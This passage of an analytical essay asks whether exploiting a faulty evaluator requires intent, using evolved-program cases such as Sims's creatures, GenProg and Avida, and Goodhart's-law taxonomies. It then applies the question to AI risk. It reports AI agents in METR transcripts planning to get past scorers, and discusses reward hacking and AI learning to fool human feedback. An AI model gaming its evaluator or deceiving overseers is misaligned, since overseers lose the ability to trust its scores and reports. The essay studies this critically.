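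It is harder to tell how often informed searches hide exploits successfully. One way to measure this would be to plant known exploits among Vesper's programs and count how many the reviewer misses, but Ishibashi and colleagues do not report such a test. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes found by reinforcement learning when asked to criticise them. The experiment cannot show whether the model failed to recognise the rest or recognised them without reporting them.

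## Does exploitation need intent, and is a mindless search an adversary?

Many of the agents that METR investigated wrote down how they might get past the scorer. Sims's swimmers, Feldt's brake controllers and GenProg's patches had no way to represent a scorer, yet they also got high scores because of faults in their evaluators. The claim that exploitation needs intent applies to every exploit, so one clear exception refutes it.

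The clearest exception comes from the audit by Qi and colleagues, in which most of the GenProg patches that passed their tests amounted to removing code and did not fix the bug. Anyone can read these patches, and a missing line of code cannot encode a belief about a test suite. Kali, which tried removals in a fixed order, got similar results without a population or inheritance. It needed only a list of changes to try and tests that accepted some of the wrong ones.

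Artificial evolution shows that exploits can happen without intent. We can't infer from it how many exploits by today's AI agents involve intent, but METR's transcripts suggest that some do.

### Was the intent somewhere else?

Programmers set up artificial evolution to get something, but that doesn't mean they intend the exploits it finds. Feldt intended to get a brake that stopped aircraft safely, and when the scores came out too good, he went looking for the fault. Nobody in the experiment intended to exploit an overflow.

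Sometimes evolution even works against what the programmer wants from the search itself. Lehman and colleagues describe "bloat", the tendency of evolved programs to fill up with code that does nothing. Most mutations do damage, but in a program that is mostly junk they usually hit code that doesn't matter. Such a program has more undamaged offspring, so programs grow over the generations until the search becomes very slow. In another experiment, evolution controlled its own mutation rate, which people expected to improve the results. Instead, it turned mutation off. This helped in the short run, because mutations are harmful on average, but it prevented any further adaptation. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution has its own "agenda" (their quotation marks).

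Those quotation marks raise a different objection. "Exploit", "cheat" and "play dead" describe what agents do, so a critic might say that the stories imply intent even though they are meant to show exploitation without it. We can check by retelling a case without such words. In Feldt's simulator, the stored force was sometimes zero when the true force would have wrecked the aircraft, and controllers that produced this combination left more copies. This version describes the same failure of the measure without mentioning an agent.

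Biologists often use such words for an effect, whatever caused it. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots that could switch on a blue light while looking for food and avoiding poison. When some robots had adapted to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to show blue at the poison. Lehman and colleagues compare this to dishonest signalling in nature, where what matters is how the signal affects the receiver. They also describe "costly genes hiding from natural selection", which is a fair description of the effect, although DNA can't hide on purpose. In that experiment, simulated organisms carried genes for secreting a substance that helped their neighbours, and the researchers then made the substance more of a burden to produce. Most populations soon lost the genes. In others, the genes survived because they shared a stretch of digital DNA with genes the organism needed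 to live, and a mutation could hardly remove one without wrecking the other.

So the complaint about vocabulary doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean that a program that "cheated" wasn't necessarily dishonest.

The reply that the population stores knowledge of the evaluator in its genes is harder to answer. Ofria's Avida organisms stalled when they received the particular numbers his test supplied, so their genomes contained information about the evaluator that affected their behavior.

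Before any organism had stalled on the test numbers, the population had no information about what stalling would achieve. It acquired that information because organisms that happened to stall escaped deletion and left descendants. The exploitation produced this information, so it cannot have required the information beforehand. The same is true of each step in an exploit built up over several steps.

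If Sims had switched from rewarding swimming to rewarding jumping, the next generation of creatures would have kept swimming until selection replaced them, whereas a gymnast who knows how the judges award points can change the routine as soon as the rules change.

Some search algorithms would pass part of this test. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski points to estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which model how fitness varies across the possible candidates and use that model to decide what to try next. The walking-robot algorithm of Mouret and colleagues partly did this by estimating where its simulator was unreliable. The argument from absence of intent therefore covers only evolutionary programs that change candidates blindly and use the score just to decide what to copy.

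### Reasons that nobody has

There is still a reason why the Avida organisms stalled, which is that those that replicated quickly during the test were deleted. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this kind of reason a free-floating rationale, meaning a reason that explains a trait even if nothing ever represented that reason. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest because it will then get all the food. The chick doesn't need to know this for the explanation to be true, because its ancestors that pushed eggs out left more descendants than those that didn't.

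In Avida, Ofria was presumably the first to understand why the exploit worked, when he figured out what had gone wrong. Exploits look clever afterwards because the person explaining one has to reason through why it works, step by step, and can easily imagine that something in the program did the same reasoning.

Dennett's view also challenges the argument, because he holds that we can treat something as having beliefs and goals if doing so predicts its behaviour well. By that standard, perhaps an evolving population does want points. Sims could have used this assumption to predict, correctly, that his creatures would exploit any energy leak they could reach. It would have worked badly for NERO, where the robots did not look for another way up the walls after the developers fixed the bug. Treating evolution as an agent is better for predicting where a search will end up than how it will respond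 when someone blocks an exploit.

### The four kinds of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the ways a measure can fail into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial kinds. In their account, a regulator (here the experimenter) has a goal *G* but can observe only a measure *M*, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on *M*.

The regressional kind requires only random error in *M*. As with the optimiser's curse, the winner's *G* tends to be lower than its *M*. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. The gaits that Mouret's team evolved, which did much worse on the real robot than in simulation, are only a partial example. The simple model assumes that the error is unrelated to the goal, but the simulator was especially inaccurate for gaits that left the robot off balance. The error also depended on the gait, so offspring could inherit it.

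In the extremal kind, selection pushes *M* to values where its old relation to *G* no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Punch's carbon atoms fit this kind well, because selection pushed them to distances where the physicists' formula failed.

Causal failures occur when an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. The simplest kind is metric manipulation, in which somebody sets the measure directly and leaves the goal untouched, as when a teacher changes the grades. The candidate program that deleted the files of correct answers did much the same, making every score perfect without improving any program.

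But in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the regulator is the one who intervenes in a causal failure. They add that if the teacher is an agent responding to someone else's rules, the case is adversarial, meaning that an agent with different goals causes the collapse. The scheme has no category for an actor that interferes with the measure but has no goals, such as the program that deleted the files. That program worked through a causal mechanism, but it was in the agent's position rather than the experimenter's.

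Avida exposes the gap more sharply. In one form of adversarial failure, an agent applies its own selection pressure, knowing that the regulator will select on *M* afterwards. Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of this. The regulator's measure is

*M* = *G* + *X*

where *X* is an error, and the agent, who has a separate goal *A*, first selects for a high value of *A* × *X*. If *X* averages zero, that product is uncorrelated with *A* across all the possibilities. Once the regulator keeps only the cases with a high *M*, though, most of those left have a large positive *X*, and among them a high product means a high *A*. The regulator's own selection delivers what the agent wanted.

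Ofria's experiment also had two selection pressures. Ordinary competition favoured organisms that replicated quickly in the normal environment, and his filter removed those that replicated quickly in the test. Together they favoured organisms with the largest gap between the two speeds. This resembles the adversarial case, except that the organisms knew nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary selection as a selection pressure, so their scheme covers evolved exploits well when the mechanism is regressional or extremal. It fits less well when selection produces the kind of result they describe only for agents.

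### Should we call the search an adversary?

In *The Goodhart Game*, John Maxwell (2019) would reserve the word "adversary" for something that looks for errors. He imagines an attacker who faces a classifier that is right 99% of the time and has an unrelated one that is right 99.9% of the time. The attacker searches for inputs on which the two disagree, and about 10 times in 11 the weaker classifier is wrong. Maxwell argues that nobody searches for errors like this under Goodhart's law. A system picks an input to maximise something, and sometimes it misjudges that input.

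An evolutionary algorithm and a saboteur behave differently when a sound solution scores higher than an exploit. Suppose a sound brake controller scores 100 and one that exploits an overflow scores 90. An evolutionary algorithm that has found both will drop the one that exploits the overflow. A saboteur would submit it anyway if 90 was enough to pass.

Quintin Pope makes a related point about AI training in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Pope argues that a computer defence which stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training technique that works 99% of the time doesn't have this problem, because gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network in small steps, does not adapt to defeat it. NERO is a similar example from evolution, since the evolved agents did not climb the walls again after the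 developers fixed the game engine.

Pope's contrast is less convincing when the defence is a filter inside an evolving population, as it was in Avida. Such a filter could keep catching 99% of new fast-replicating mutants and still fail in practice, without any attacker adapting to it, because the few that escape outbreed the rest and can pass on whatever let them through.

People who favour the word "adversary" care about where the search ends up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Goodhart's Curse* that even neutral optimisation of a measure leads to the places where the measure is too high. In one example, an agent chooses between ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and its estimates of them are off by about $2. The other five would each lose $20, and its estimates of them are off by about $100. Each estimate is right on average. If the errors follow a normal distribution,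 the best of the good actions will look worth about $12, and there is roughly a 90% chance that at least one of the bad ones will look better still. The agent then picks an action that loses $20. The worst-measured options were the most likely to come out on top, even though the agent did not look for them.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has convincingly worked out the exact conditions for this, and that picking the highest measure is sometimes still the best strategy. The example depends on the worst actions also having the least reliable estimates.

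*AI safety mindset*, also by Yudkowsky, compares the task with building a bridge. An engineer needs to find one design that stays up. A designer of secure software needs one that withstands every attack an opponent can think of, which is harder to achieve and to confirm. A fitness function is closer to the secure software. An evolutionary algorithm breeds from whatever the evaluator overrates, so it concentrates on the evaluator's weak points, whereas wind doesn't blow harder on a bridge because one of its bolts is loose.

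*AI safety mindset* also mentions people who work to a very high standard without an enemy. NASA's engineers would not accept a space probe whose software crashes when the planets line up, however unlikely that is, because the probe has to work the first time. An experimenter can therefore accept most of the practical advice and still reject the word "adversary". Lehman and colleagues also give advice that applies without an enemy. They advise practitioners to adopt "an adversarial mindset", looking for ways an agent could exploit design decisions that seem harmless, and to watch their simulated solutions regularly.

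The AI safety organisation FAR.AI deliberately uses the word "adversary" loosely. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses plans in which one AI system helps to train or check another, and notes that the adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as gradient descent. In its analysis, the important factors are whether the main system is trained to maximise the helper's output and how well it can find the helper's weaknesses. FAR.AI's researchers had demonstrated such weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. KataGo's strong average play did not protect it against a search directed at its faults. A program trained specifically to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, won 97% of its games against a superhuman version.

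### Selection and control

Part of this dispute comes from treating a search and a schemer as the same kind of thing. Demski distinguishes selection from control. A selection process can try many options, gets feedback on each and needs only one good result at the end. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, has a single path through the world, so it has to use its sensor readings to choose each turn well.

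Under this distinction, Sims's algorithm is a selection process, and the things it produced are of a different kind. Demski ranks examples from bottle caps, which do one job without sensing anything, through thermostats and plants to guided missiles and chess programs. Sims's falling towers were about as sophisticated as bottle caps, while his light-followers were more like thermostats. The selection process could find a clever-looking exploit without producing a clever controller.

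The distinction also suggests which defences will work. A burglar is a controller who usually gets few further attempts after being caught, so the burglar has reason to study the house first, and the owner has reason to keep the alarm code secret. Selection can go through thousands of failures using only some computing time, and it works without any knowledge of the fitness function, so keeping that function secret from Sims's creatures would have protected nothing. Reducing the number of tries helps against selection, as does removing partial credit that would let an exploit build up gradually.

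An intelligent attacker can also seek out signs of partial success that the designer never meant to reveal. *AI safety mindset* describes a program that answers only "yes" or "no" to a password. It compares the letters in order and stops at the first wrong one, so a guess with a correct first letter takes very slightly longer to reject. Someone who times a large number of answers can recover the password one letter at a time. An evolutionary algorithm scored only on getting a "yes" would make no use of the timing, because it selects only on score and the timing doesn't affect the score.

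Demski has doubts about the distinction. By one definition, only the final output matters in selection, while every step matters in control. Natural selection fits that definition badly because organisms have to survive all along the way, and Avida fits it badly for the same reason. Search algorithms that plan their next test carefully also contain some control, and a chess program chooses each move by searching through many. Demski ends the essay still somewhat confused about it. The boundary is clear enough for Sims's creatures, though, and I would keep half of the security expert's outlook for them. An experimenter should judge an evaluator by the worst error the search can reach, as if facing an adversary, but should not expect the search to resent a patch, hide from a check that doesn't exist or want anybody to fail.

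### Bad science without cheats

Selection on a faulty measure also happens outside computing. In 2016 Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath published a model of what they called the natural selection of bad science. Laboratories in the model compete on how much they publish, and successful ones pass on their methods, much as real laboratories train students who go on to found their own. SPSP's *Bad science evolves*, written for psychologists, explains that methods which produce more false positives become associated with success and spread, even if nobody strategises, cheats or slacks off. Honest misunderstandings of statistics can spread this way too if they lead to publications.

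The effect could be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that one hypothesis in ten is true. A careful laboratory tests 100 hypotheses, detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. On average, it gets 8 true findings and 4.5 false ones. In the same time, a hasty laboratory tests 200, detects 50% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 20% of the false ones. It gets 10 true findings and 36 false ones. If journals print every positive result, the hasty laboratory publishes nearly four times as much, but more than three-quarters of its findings are false, compared with about a third of the careful laboratory's. This can happen even if everyone in both laboratories is doing their honest best.

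FORRT's replication catalogue entry *The natural selection of bad science* records that Kohrt and colleagues reproduced the model's results in 2023 with one exception. This makes a programming mistake unlikely, but it doesn't show that real science works this way. Real scientists know what journals like to print, and some of them cheat. The model leaves strategy out, so it can show only that strategy isn't required. The model omits strategy as a simplification, whereas the systems in Sims's and Ofria's experiments actually had none.

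The remedies are also similar. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, want institutions to stop rewarding the quantity and impact of publications. Because that is slow, they also look at changes that could work sooner. As with evolved exploits, telling researchers to be honest would not be enough, because dishonesty doesn't drive the process.

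In 2023, Yohan John and colleagues argued more generally that whenever incentives or selection act on an imperfect stand-in for a goal, pressure arises that tends to make the stand-in worse. They applied this "proxy failure" to brains, markets and animal signals as well as to institutions. Proxy failure is easier to establish with Feldt's brake than with a peacock's tail, because an experimenter can tell us what a fitness function was for. Nobody set a goal for the tail, so a biologist has to choose one before saying that the tail has failed to serve it.

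### What this lends to arguments about AI risk

Many arguments about catastrophic AI risk involve a scheming AI, which behaves well in tests because it understands them and has other goals. Evolved exploits show that a measure can fail without a schemer. Even if a developer could prove that a model had no hidden plans, its high score on a safety test might still come from a fault in the test. *Goodhart's Curse* makes the same point with a genie that is not evil but finds the loophole in a wish because it looks for whatever best satisfies the wording.

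A failed measure falls far short of a catastrophe, however. Sims, for example, lost some computing time. An exploit would be catastrophic only if it happened outside the laboratory, did enormous harm and did it before anyone could stop it. We can't learn how likely any of that is from evolved exploits, and Marklund and colleagues' proof suggests that the worst outcomes require a competence that blind search lacks.

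Critics can fairly add that the evolved exploits people noticed were local and repairable. Each depended on a particular simulator or set of tests, and most disappeared after a patch or two. But some exploits are harder to notice than a tower falling over. Three years passed before Qi and colleagues showed that most of GenProg's reported repairs had not fixed the bugs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises a similar worry about human feedback. People can correct an AI that exploits its reward, but the AI may find new exploits faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool people. In 2023 FAR.AI gave a subjective estimate of 20% for the chance of solving such vulnerabilities before AI transforms the world.

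Pope has a more basic objection to drawing lessons from evolution. Biological evolution shapes the genome, which sets up a brain that then learns for itself, and children do not inherit what their parents learned. Training, by contrast, adjusts a neural network's behaviour directly. This is a good objection to comparisons with human history, but it is weaker here. GenProg's patches and Sims's creatures did not learn, so selection acted on their behaviour about as directly as training acts on a network's. The objection applies better to Ellefsen's agents, which were meant to learn which items were poisonous.

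There is also a dispute about whether trained systems pursue reward. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argues that reward shapes a network during training but does not necessarily become the thing the network pursues. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and holds that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do make reward the target. It calls for proofs or experiments that would settle the question. Pope, whose view is like Turner's, writes that language models predict text without wanting to, much as water runs downhill but never digs its lake bed deeper to get lower.

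The evolved cases support Turner on one point, which is that selecting for high scores need not produce anything that seeks them. Selection for speed produced swimmers that were fast in the simulator but did not seek high scores. An exploit alone is therefore poor evidence that a model wants reward, which weakens some arguments about AI risk. The measure still fails in the same way whether or not the model wants the score. To find out what the model wants, a researcher would have to separate the score from the task, for instance by repeatedly offering the model a choice between a high score with the task undone and a finished task for no score.
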